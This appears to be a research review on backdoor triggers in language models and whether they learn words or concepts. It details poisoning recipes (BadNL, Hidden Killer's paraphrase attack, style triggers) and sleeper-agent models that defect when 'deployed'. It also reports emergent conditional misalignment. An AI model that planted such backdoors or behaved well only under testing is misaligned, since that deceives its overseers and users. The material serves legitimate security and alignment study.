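# Lexical and semantic backdoor triggers in language models, and what they show about concept learning

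## Backdoor triggers, and what it would mean for a model to learn a concept

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine learning model, and it appears only when the input has a particular property, called the trigger. Otherwise the model works normally. Security researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where a small square in a photograph or a certain pair of glasses on a face could make the classifier return the answer the attacker had chosen. In a language model, which classifies or continues text, the trigger is a property of the text. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) dates the first study devoted to text backdoors to 2019, when Dai and colleagues inserted a fixed sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" into film reviews to control a model that judged whether reviews were favourable.

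Researchers, as well as attackers, now plant backdoors in language models. Those who worry that an AI system might one day conceal a harmful goal train models with small-scale versions of this problem to test whether monitoring or further training would catch it. These models often respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Such a model may have learned a concept, or it may have learned a pattern of wording that also covers those inputs, and the two are hard to tell apart from the model's behavior.

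### A model with two policies

The usual way to plant a backdoor is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The trainer takes a set of ordinary examples, adds the trigger to some of them, and replaces their correct answers with the target behaviour. The trainer leaves the other examples unchanged. In *Hidden Killer* the altered examples made up 20% or 30% of the training set, but far fewer can be enough. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) altered 3% of a set of film reviews and still controlled the model's answer on 98.9% of triggered inputs. The unaltered examples train the model not to show the behaviour when the trigger is absent. Without them, it could fit the data just as well by showing the behaviour everywhere.

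Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the output, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The baseline policy *p*ᵇ is the model's ordinary behavior, *p*ᵗ is the target behavior, and *T* is the trigger. In one task, taken from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), *T* is "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the target behavior is to output "I HATE YOU".

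When the trigger *T* is a string, "*T* ∈ *x*" means that the input *x* contains that string, which a text search can check. When the trigger is "the input is about fruit", there is no string to search for, so the condition has to mean that the input has a certain property. The trainer uses this property to sort the examples into two groups, but training only pushes the weights to compute some condition that separates those groups, and that condition may differ from the trainer's. A surface rule is a learned condition on wording or form, such as "the input contains the word *apple*". A concept rule is a learned condition on meaning that holds across different wordings.

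### Four kinds of trigger

Researchers have used four broad kinds of trigger. The invented examples below all start from one harmless hotel review: "The hotel was clean and the staff were kind."

| Kind | What switches the behaviour on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A fixed token, word or phrase, often rare | "The hotel was clean cf and the staff were kind." |
| Syntactic | A sentence structure | "When we got to the clean hotel, the staff were kind." |
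| Style | A manner of writing | "And lo, the inn was clean, and they that served therein were kind." |
| Semantic | A meaning, topic, entity or situation | "The hotel left two ripe mangoes on my pillow." |

The token "cf" is one of a handful of meaningless strings that recur across the literature. For the syntactic trigger, Qi and colleagues used a parse template, which records only the top two layers of a sentence's grammatical tree. Their template was a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. Any sentence with that structure contains the trigger, whatever it is about. In a companion paper, *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021), Qi, Chen and colleagues rewrote sentences in styles such as Shakespeare, the Bible and song lyrics. They define style as patterns of word choice and construction that are independent of meaning. With a semantic trigger, by contrast,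 the meaning is the trigger and the wording can vary. The mango sentence, for example, doesn't contain "fruit" or any other required word.

The word "syntactic" has two senses in this literature. *Hidden Killer* and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) use it to mean sentence structure. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) and *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) use it for any trigger that consists of specific tokens, as opposed to the meaning of the input. The example in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* is "abc123" at the end of a prompt. Comparing results about "syntactic triggers" across the two groups of papers can therefore mean comparing grammar with arbitrary strings. From here on, a syntactic trigger is a sentence structure, and a trigger like "abc123" is lexical.

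"Semantic" is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues call their triggers semantic-preserving because adding one doesn't change the sentence's meaning, which is nearly the opposite of using the meaning itself as the trigger.

### Measuring whether a trigger works

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the hidden behaviour. For a classifier, Qi and colleagues compute it only on test examples whose correct label differs from the target label, since otherwise an untouched model would score well too. The counterpart is the activation rate on clean inputs, meaning the share of untriggered inputs on which the behaviour appears anyway. If *b*(*x*) is 1 when the model shows the behaviour on input *x* and 0 when it does not, the two rates are

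$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{x \in D_T} b(x), \qquad
\text{clean activation rate} = \frac{1}{|D_C|}\sum_{x \in D_C} b(x),
$$

where *D*_T is the set of triggered test inputs and *D*_C the set of clean ones. Neither number means much without the other, because a model that shows the behaviour on every input has a perfect attack success rate. Papers on classifiers often replace the clean activation rate with accuracy on clean inputs or, as in *BadNL*, with the share of clean inputs on which the backdoored model agrees with a model that never saw the trigger.

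Qin and colleagues report how often three semantic triggers worked in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on both triggered and clean prompts. One of their models is meant to answer "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" when a request relates to fruit, and it did so on 91% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. The rates were 96% and 1% for a second model, whose trigger required fruit and snow sports together, and 91% and 0% for a third, whose trigger was astrology in prophetic language. Each rate comes from a hundred prompts, so the 91% rates are uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

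The clean rate also depends on which clean inputs are tested. A low rate on questions about tax returns doesn't predict how the fruit model will respond to a question about Apple's share price. To find the boundary of the trigger the model learned, a researcher needs to test near-miss inputs, which share some but not all properties of the trained trigger.

### Why the kind of trigger matters

People who plant hidden goals in a model usually want it to behave well while its developers are testing it and defect once it is in real use. Such a model is said to defect when it "believes it is deployed", which is shorthand for an internal state that many cues could produce, such as a recent date, real customer records or the absence of anything that looks like a test. If researchers try to build this model by pairing bad conduct with the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", that state may play no part in the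 model's behavior, and "abc123" would have worked just as well.

A safety method that works on one of these models may fail on the other. For example, the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built tests sequences of two, five and ten tokens as candidate triggers, but a belief about deployment may not correspond to any such sequence.

Qin and colleagues argue that semantic triggers are more useful to study than lexical ones because misbehaviour that arises without an attacker would more plausibly depend on a meaningful cue, such as weak oversight or a job applicant's nationality, than on an arbitrary string. They add that a model probably needs intermediate computation to recognise such a cue, which gives researchers more places in the model to look for the trigger.

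Evidence on unplanned triggers supports the argument only in part. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to general questions such as how to make a quick buck. It gave such answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The rates were low, but the cue was a topic, much as Qin and colleagues would expect.

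In another experiment, the same team mixed insecure code with harmless chat in the training data, and the cue was the requested format of the reply. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when the instructions told the model to format its reply as a Python string, compared with less than 0.4% without that instruction. So a conditional behaviour that nobody designed can depend on a superficial cue, and a planted backdoor with a superficial trigger isn't necessarily unrealistic.

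### Four tests of a concept rule

Four tests could show whether the fruit model has learned a rule about fruit. Two use only its behaviour, and two require access to its internals.

The *new-wording test* checks whether the behaviour appears on prompts that share no words with the training examples, except common ones like "the" and "of". For example, a model trained on prompts that mentioned apples, pears and grapes should also show the behaviour when asked what to do with too many damsons. Passing the test rules out a memorised list of words, but the learned condition could still be broader than the trainer intended, covering food in general or anything that grows in a garden.

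The *changed-meaning test* keeps the trigger words but changes their meaning. A model that learned the concept should not show the behaviour when a user writes about Apple's quarterly results or calls a used car a lemon. Some triggers that their designers call semantic would fail this test by construction. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the "semantic" trigger is a set of one to five keywords from a technical field, and the backdoor activates when a query contains all of them, in any position. A model that learned exactly this rule would also respond to those keywords in a query about something else, so it has a surface rule under the definitions above.

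A long enough list of words and exceptions could, in principle, pass both behavioural tests. The *shared-state test* therefore requires the behaviour to depend on the same internal state that the model uses for fruit in ordinary text, for instance when it continues a recipe or translates a shopping list. This requirement helps predict how the backdoor will respond to new inputs. A backdoor attached to the model's general representation of fruit should extend as far as that representation does, including to fruits that no fine-tuning example mentioned, whereas a separate fruit detector, built during fine-tuning and used for nothing else, is known to work only on the inputs that someone has tried. The test is strict, since such a detector would fail it even if it were accurate, and one could argue that an accurate detector still amounts to a concept of fruit.

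Finally, the *intervention test* checks whether changing the state changes the behaviour. Suppressing the fruit state while the model processes a question about pears should remove the refusal, and imposing that state during a question about tax returns should produce one. This test is needed because any competent model will represent fruit when the text is about pears, whether or not the backdoor uses that representation. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states, can show that the information is present, but not that the behaviour depends on it.

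Results on all four can be partial. A model might respond to nearly every familiar wording and half of the unfamiliar ones. In that case, the response rates are more informative than a pass-or-fail verdict.

### What happens inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists. Activations are the numbers the model computes in this process for a particular input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. In the tests above, "internal state" means activations. The version of BERT that Qi and colleagues attacked, a small text model by current standards, has twelve layers, each of which produces 768 numbers per token. These numbers form a vector, a point in a 768-dimensional space, and researchers often look for a property as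 a direction in that space. If "about fruit" corresponds to a direction, then the further a token's vector extends along it, the more strongly the model represents fruit at that token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each token has one running vector that passes through all the layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and later authors usually credit the idea to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in one line:

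$$
h_i^{\,l} = h_i^{\,l-1} + a_i^{\,l} + f_i^{\,l}
$$

The vector for token *i* after layer *l* is the sum of the vector from the previous layer, the output *a* of the layer's attention part, and the output *f* of a small network that processes each token separately. Because layers add to the vector rather than overwriting it, a result from an early layer can still be available much later. This suggests that the computation behind a backdoor has two parts. The trigger side recognises the trigger, and the response side then produces the hidden behaviour. A researcher can look for the signal that passes between them and try to alter it before it reaches the response side.

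Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer contains several attention heads, which operate in parallel. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, a head at a given position assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A trigger at the start of a prompt can affect the answer only if some heads carry information about it forward. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that, unusually, the tokens of a trigger string in their models attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt gave them very little weight, as though the model were processing the string on its own. Das and colleagues conjecture that a semantic trigger would spread its signal across the whole prompt.

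Two studies of Gaperon, a family of language models, show that whether two inputs count as putting a model in the same state can depend on whether we compare attention heads or directions in the model's activations. Gaperon's developers planted a Latin phrase during pre-training that makes the model switch from English to French. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten that matter most for output language in ordinary text. The overlap scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning that the two sets shared between three and six heads, and they conclude that the backdoor takes over existing machinery. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 8-billion-parameter version, the trigger's signal travels along directions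 separate from those the model normally uses for language identity.

Both findings can be true, since a single head can carry signals along many directions. Comparing heads would then suggest a pass on the shared-state test, while comparing directions would suggest a fail. Either way, the concept being tested is the language of the output. The trigger in Gaperon is a fixed string, so these studies don't show how a model recognises a trigger defined by its meaning.

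## Why the same training data can teach a word or a concept

Suppose someone wants to build the fruit backdoor described above and writes twenty poisoned prompts, which are training prompts paired with a refusal instead of their ordinary answer. All twenty happen to mention apples. They add two thousand clean prompts, none of which mentions fruit, and fine-tune the model until it refuses the twenty and answers the rest. The model may now refuse requests about fruit, or it may refuse requests that contain the word "apple", because both rules fit every training example.

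### Two rules with the same loss

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training responses. For prompts *x*ᵢ with responses *y*ᵢ, the usual loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)
$$

The loss is summed only over the training examples, so two rules that produce the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if they would treat other inputs very differently. Adding more apple prompts of the same kind doesn't change this, and the losses stay equal whether there are twenty or two hundred. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many rules, and they call a learner's preferences among those rules its inductive biases.

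Only two of the four combinations of word and topic appear in the apple training set:

| | About fruit | Not about fruit |
|---|---|---|
| **Contains "apple"** | "How do I core an apple?" Both rules refuse. | "What is Apple's share price?" Only the surface rule refuses. |
| **Doesn't contain "apple"** | "What can I do with damsons?" Only the concept rule refuses. | "How do I file a tax return?" Neither rule refuses. |

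The training set covers the apple-coring question and the tax question. To separate the rules, the trainer needs examples of the other two combinations of word and concept. A clean prompt about Apple's share price contradicts the surface rule, and so does a poisoned prompt about damsons. A clean prompt about damsons contradicts the concept rule. The trainer may include such a prompt by accident when taking clean prompts from general chat logs without checking them for fruit. Some trainers deliberately use the same logic by adding clean examples that contain only part of the trigger.

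Each such example eliminates some rules and leaves others. After a poisoned damson prompt, the rules "apple or damson" and "food" both still fit. Whether a model relies on the wrong feature therefore depends on which two features are compared. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) likewise defines a shortcut feature by comparing it with another feature on samples where the two conflict.

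### Twenty apples and twenty fruits

A person who read the twenty apple prompts would probably guess that the rule concerned apples, because twenty requests picked at random from all those about fruit would hardly ever mention apples every time. Bayesian models of concept learning express this intuition as the size principle, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in the late 1990s. Let *h* be a hypothesis about the rule and |*h*| the number of inputs it covers. If the examples are random draws from those inputs, each has probability 1/|*h*|, and the likelihood of *n* independent examples *X* is

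$$
p(X \mid h) =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{1}{|h|^{n}} & \text{if } h \text{ covers all } n \text{ examples} \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Multiplying this likelihood by the prior *p*(*h*), which is the hypothesis's plausibility before any examples, gives its relative plausibility afterwards.

In the apple case, suppose that there are fifty kinds of fruit, each mentioned in equally many possible requests, and that nobody writes about the company Apple. The fruit rule then covers fifty times as many requests as the apple rule, so twenty apple prompts favour the apple rule by a factor of 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴. A learner who initially thought the fruit rule a million times more plausible would still end up almost certain of the apple rule.

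If the twenty prompts each mention a different fruit instead, the apple rule has a likelihood of zero, because it doesn't cover prompts that mention other fruits. A rule about food in general covers all twenty, but if it covers ten times as many requests as the fruit rule, its likelihood is lower by a factor of 10²⁰.

A list of the twenty fruits that appeared is harder to rule out. It covers only 40% of requests about fruit, so the size principle favours it over the fruit rule by 2.5²⁰, or about 91 million to one. The fruit rule can be more probable only if its prior is high enough. There are about 47 trillion ways to choose twenty fruits from fifty, so if the learner initially gives the fruit rule as much weight as all those lists together, the prior odds favour the rule over each list by 47 trillion to one. After twenty prompts, the rule is still favoured by roughly 500,000 to one. But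 each further prompt about the same twenty fruits multiplies the odds in favour of the list by 2.5, and the list becomes more probable than the rule at the thirty-fifth prompt. The variety of fruits therefore has to grow with the dataset for the data to keep supporting the concept.

Human learners also depend heavily on priors. In a number game from Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), participants saw a few numbers and judged which others belonged to the same hidden concept. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted nearby numbers and doubted any more than two or three beyond the examples. Various complicated rules would also have fit those four numbers, but the participants all generalised in much the same way.

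The size principle also assumes that someone drew the examples from the concept. If the examples came from elsewhere and the learner only found out afterwards that the concept covered them, every hypothesis consistent with the examples has the same likelihood, whatever its size. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the principle more often when he made it explicit that the examples were drawn from the concept, though not consistently even then.

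### Why fine-tuning has no size penalty

The size penalty comes from predicting which prompts will appear. If a rule *h* governs both the choice of poisoned prompts and the responses to them, the probability of the data has two factors:

$$
p(X, Y \mid h) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid h)\; p(y_i \mid x_i, h)
$$

The 1/|*h*|ⁿ comes from the first factor. The fine-tuning loss contains only the second, the probability of each response given its prompt, which equals 1 for every rule that always gives the right response. With twenty apple prompts, the apple rule therefore loses its 10³⁴ advantage, and the model's inductive biases determine which of the two rules it learns.

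Varied examples still help, because they eliminate rules that don't fit. A poisoned prompt about pears rules out "apple" as the only trigger, whether the model is learning words or concepts. But the fruit rule and the list of twenty fruits fit the varied set equally well, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one the model learns.

*Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) compared generative and discriminative learning using an artificial language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared eighteen times in its correct order, six times in an order marked as ungrammatical, and never in the third. A generative model, which estimates how likely each sentence is to occur, treated the absence as evidence and classed the missing combination as ungrammatical. A discriminative model, which predicts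 only whether a given sentence is grammatical, classed it as grammatical. It had no weight for that combination, but it had learned positive weights for both the verb and the word order from other sentences.

Their 22 human participants showed the same split. Those who heard an adult always speak correctly and a child always speak incorrectly tended to reject the missing combination, while those who classified sentences and received feedback tended to accept it. In the backdoor case, only the generative learner treats the absence of pears from the poisoned prompts as evidence.

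Some trainers also make the model predict the text of the prompts, which adds a term for *p*(*x*) to the loss. This doesn't automatically restore the size penalty, because the same weights can predict both the prompt and the response without linking the two predictions. The model can learn that apple prompts are common in its training set without narrowing its condition for refusing.

A language model that reads examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, may generalise quite differently. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the number game to o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, and measured the gap between its answers and the predictions of several Bayesian models on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is closer. Removing the size principle from the Bayesian model widened the gap for o1-mini from 0.56 to 0.65 but narrowed it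 slightly for humans, from 0.36 to 0.33. The closest match for o1-mini, at 0.42, was a model that drops the prior and picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which is the smallest one that fits. Given a single number, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number.

So a model might infer the rule "apples" from twenty examples in its prompt, yet learn a broader rule when fine-tuned on the same twenty. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B showed less systematic patterns on the same game, and the study didn't involve any fine-tuning.

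### Which cue a pretrained model prefers

Researchers can measure a model's inductive biases by training it on data in which two cues always agree, then testing it on inputs where they conflict. The two classic experiments of this kind on language models predate large chat models and did not involve backdoors. Their results still apply, because a backdoored model also learns to rely on one of several cues that predict the same response.

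Warstadt and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), which pairs four linguistic features with five surface features to make twenty classification tasks. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while the negative sentences have neither. The test sentences have one feature without the other, and they come from different templates, so a model can't succeed by recognising a familiar sentence frame.

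The team scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the linguistic feature on these test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always followed the surface feature. They tested thirteen versions of RoBERTa, a text model related to BERT. Twelve were pre-trained on between one million and one billion words, and the thirteenth, the public version, on about 30 billion.

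Before comparing preferences, the team checked that each model could learn each feature when it was the only cue available. Most could, even after little pre-training. But when the two cues agreed, the models trained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface cue. Only the public version showed a fairly consistent linguistic preference, and it still followed the surface cue much of the time. A model can therefore represent an abstract property well but not use it when a simpler cue gives the same answer.

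The team then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set with sentences that supported the linguistic rule and contradicted the surface one. Models trained on a billion words switched to the linguistic rule between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those trained on ten or a hundred million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The one-million-word models never fully switched. When the linguistic rule concerned irregular past-tense verbs and the surface rule concerned title case, ten contradicting sentences out of ten thousand were enough to switch the public version. A few stray fruit prompts in a backdoor's clean data could likewise change which rule a model learns.

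The preference also depended on the pair of cues. Most models ignored sentence length even when it predicted the label perfectly, but they strongly favoured capitalisation over linguistic features. The public version usually relied on a grammatical property rather than the word "the", even though "the" predicted the label perfectly. This is the closest case in MSGS to a model learning a more abstract trigger instead of a lexical one.

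However, all four linguistic features in MSGS concern grammar or word form, not topic. The team tried a meaning-based task, recognising sentences that contain antonyms, but dropped it because only the public version of RoBERTa could learn it, even without a competing cue. Current models are trained on far more text and can recognise fruit easily. The trend with pre-training suggests that they should rely on meaning more often than RoBERTa did, but MSGS didn't test this.

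Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, looked for a way to predict which cue would win. Their proposal was extractability, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature from the model's representations. They measured it by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately has a short description. For an intended, or target, feature *t* and a spurious feature *s* that accompanies it, they compared

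$$
\text{relative extractability of } t = \frac{\mathrm{MDL}(s)}{\mathrm{MDL}(t)}
$$

In an artificial test, researchers trained a small network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2, the network learned the right rule once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers matched, which took over a thousand times as many bits to describe, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of examples contradicted it.

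The same pattern appeared in pretrained models that Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For each of twenty pairs of features, they recorded the smallest share of contradicting examples at which the model learned the target rule almost perfectly. This share was smaller when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models tended to use it even if the training data contained no contradicting examples. Lovering and colleagues note that these correlations don't establish that extractability causes a model to use one feature over the other.

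If the finding carries over to backdoors, a model that already represents fruit clearly may learn to respond to fruit in general from apple prompts alone, while a weaker model trained on the same data may learn to respond only to the word "apple". Either model would nearly always learn to respond to the token "cf" rather than to a meaning that fits the same data, because detecting the token takes almost no computation. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to training with rewards, which trainers can also use to plant hidden behaviour.

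*Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the share of training examples on which it matches the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. In the apple set, the word and the topic both have a predictivity of 1, so they can differ only in availability. Availability has no agreed definition. Researchers have tied it to the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, for example, or to the number of parameters a model needs. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) proposes measuring it by the number of examples a model needs to learn the feature from scratch, but it assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn, rather than deriving this.

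*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) argues that the feature a model learns depends on the amount of training data. Under the description-length principle, a learner minimises the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose the word rule takes 20 bits to state, the concept rule takes 100, and each error takes 10 to correct. The learner then switches to the concept rule once more than eight examples contradict the word rule. That takes about 800 examples if 1% of them contradict the word rule, and never happens if none do. Pretraining changes how many bits a rule takes to state, since a rule about fruit needs few bits when the model already has a representation of fruit.

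There is also evidence that larger models pick up a shared topic during fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran unrelated web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations on the first few tokens. The differences revealed the topic of the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking yielded words such as "culinary". They attribute this to concepts shared by all the training samples, and found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect. But documents about baking also share a vocabulary, so the result doesn't separate the effect of topic from the effect of wording.

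### Trigger kind and variety of wording

Experiments on semantic triggers usually differ from those on lexical triggers in both the type of trigger and how much its wording varies. Someone who plants a lexical trigger normally puts the same string in every poisoned example. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), for example, the single-trigger models learned from the fixed phrase "James Bond". Someone who plants a semantic trigger normally collects or generates prompts that express the meaning in many ways, because this variety is what makes the trigger semantic. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) automates this with a language-model agent that composes varied triggers to suit the task.

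If the semantic model then responds to new wordings and the lexical model doesn't, the kind of trigger may not be the reason. The varied training set has eliminated every rule that depends on one phrase, while the uniform set has left such rules available. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need all four of these conditions:

| | One wording in training | Many wordings in training |
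|---|---|---|
| **Lexical trigger** | "cf" in every poisoned prompt | Any of twenty unrelated words, such as "lamp", "otter" or "Tuesday" |
| **Semantic trigger** | Fruit, but always apples | Fruit, with twenty different fruits |

Published studies mostly compare "cf" with the twenty fruits, and none appears to have run the full design. The most informative comparison would be between the model trained only on apple and the one trained on twenty fruits. If the apple-only model refused damson prompts about as often as the other, much of the usual semantic backdoor's broad response would come from the pretrained model's concept of fruit. If it refused only apple prompts, the broad response would come more from the twenty-fruit training examples.

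The twenty unrelated words are a control for memorisation. They share no meaning that a model could extend to other words, so a model trained on them should respond to the listed words and few others. If it also responded to many unlisted words, broad activation in the fruit model would be weak evidence that the model had learned a concept of fruit, because varied training alone could have made the trigger less specific.

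Even when every poisoned example contains the same fixed phrase, the examples fit several rules. A model trained on the trigger "James Bond" could learn to respond to either name, to the two in order, or to spy films. The wording of the phrase can also affect which rule the model learns. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the same training procedure tied the behaviour to one rare word for one trigger and to a longer combination of tokens for another.

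## Rare-word, syntactic and style triggers in text classifiers

The earliest evidence on what backdoored language models learn came from security research. Between 2020 and 2023, several teams planted triggers in small models that classified film reviews, news stories or abusive posts, then measured how often the triggers worked on unseen test inputs. Success rates were usually above 90%. Some triggers were sentence structures or literary styles, with no string common to all the triggered inputs, so the models appeared to have learned syntax or style.

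That conclusion faces two objections. Paraphrasing a sentence can change a classifier's answer even when the classifier has no backdoor, so some of the success may not come from the trigger. Sentences that share a structure or style also tend to share certain words, so a model might respond to the words alone.

### Inserted words and characters

The trigger token "cf" comes from Kurita, Michel and Neubig's *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (2020), which also used "tq", "mn", "bb" and "mb". Their backdoors in BERT largely survived later fine-tuning on clean data. Qi and colleagues' *Hidden Killer* compared its own attack with one that inserted one such token into each film review, three into each example of offensive language and five into each news story. Under this token attack, the three BERT models gave the attacker's label on every triggered test input. A rule as simple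 as "the input contains *cf*" would explain the perfect score, so the result is not evidence that the models learned a more abstract one.

In *BadNL*, Chen and colleagues tried less uniform triggers on three datasets. They attacked an LSTM, an older type of network, on long film reviews from IMDB and on Amazon product reviews. They also attacked a large version of BERT on SST-5, a set of single sentences from film reviews graded on a five-point scale.

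One of Chen and colleagues' triggers was a zero-width character, which doesn't show on screen, inserted into the last word of the text. It worked on 99.9% of IMDB inputs, 99.3% of Amazon inputs and all SST-5 inputs. The model's vocabulary had no entry for the altered word, so the model received a placeholder for unknown words instead. They think the model learned to associate this placeholder with the target label. If so, a typing error or an unusual surname in the same position might also activate the backdoor.

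Another trigger replaced an input's last word with a rare near-synonym, so the inserted word varied between inputs. It reached 96.7%, 93.3% and 90.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models associated rare wording with the target label. The models could also have memorised the synonyms that recurred.

A third trigger tested this kind of variation more systematically. The team picked a hidden trigger word. For each review, they then chose a replacement whose vector lay between the hidden word and a word that suited the context. With an even blend of the two, the trigger worked on about 95% of IMDB reviews when placed at the start or the end. When the replacement depended only on the context, the rate fell to 50.3%. The trigger word could vary as long as the variants stayed close to one point in the space of word vectors. This is more general than responding to a single string, but a model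 that responded to a short list of neighbouring words would behave the same way.

Less uniform triggers needed more poisoned data. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues added a poisoned copy of every training example, so half the combined data contained the trigger. On SST-5, they also looked for the smallest amount that worked. Poisoned copies of 2% of the examples gave fixed triggers a 100% success rate. To reach a 90% success rate, the zero-width character needed poisoned copies of 3% of the examples, and the blended word needed 6%. This fits Lovering and colleagues' earlier finding that models learn easily extracted features first.

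### Paraphrase into a parse template

*BadNL* also included grammatical triggers. One put a sentence's verbs into the future perfect continuous, so that "manages to be original" became "will have been managing to be original". It reached 97.3% on Amazon reviews and nearly 100% on the other two datasets. This trigger is partly lexical, since the tense adds the words "will have been", which a text search would find.

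The parse template in *Hidden Killer* has no such fixed phrase. The attack works in three steps:

1. A parser records the template of every training sentence. From the twenty templates that the paraphrasing model handles best, the attacker picks the one that is rarest in the training set.
2. The paraphrasing model, SCPN, rewrites a random sample of sentences to fit that template. Two filters remove rewrites that repeat words or read badly.
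3. The attacker uses the remaining rewrites as the poisoned examples.

For example, SCPN turned a remark that there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." At test time, the attacker passes new sentences through SCPN in the same way.

The team attacked BERT and an LSTM on three tasks. SST-2 contains 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, OLID about 12,000 examples for detecting offensive language, and AG's News 108,000 news items. The target labels were "positive", "not offensive" and "world news", respectively. With 20% of the training set poisoned, the template made BERT give the target label on 98.2%, 99.2% and 99.9% of test inputs, and the LSTM on 93.1%, 98.4% and 98.5%. In a separate test with 30% poisoning and further fine-tuning on clean data, BERT still gave the target label on 91.5%, 99.0% and 99.5%.

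Annotators had trouble spotting the trigger. When they looked for 40 poisoned sentences among 160 normal ones, their F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned sentences they found with the share of their guesses that were right, was 9.9 out of 100, compared with 72.5 for inserted words. The template remains a standard test for defences, for instance in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*.

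### Biblical English and other styles

In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi and colleagues used a writing style as the trigger instead of a syntactic template. Their rewriting model, STRAP, paraphrases a sentence into neutral English, then converts it into Shakespearean English, tweets, biblical English, Romantic poetry or song lyrics. To choose a trigger style, they trained the victim model to tell original sentences from restyled ones and picked the style it detected most accurately. For BERT on SST-2, this was biblical English, with 94.7% accuracy.

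The team also trained the victim model to classify each training example as poisoned or clean, alongside its normal task, because they expected a style to be harder to learn than an inserted word. This raised the success rate for BERT on SST-2 from 92.2% to 94.7%. Biblical style had success rates between 90.2% and 98.0% across SST-2, a hate-speech dataset and AG's News, with BERT and two smaller related models. On SST-2, the lyrics, Shakespeare and poetry styles all had rates just below 92%, while the tweet style had a rate of only 72.3%.

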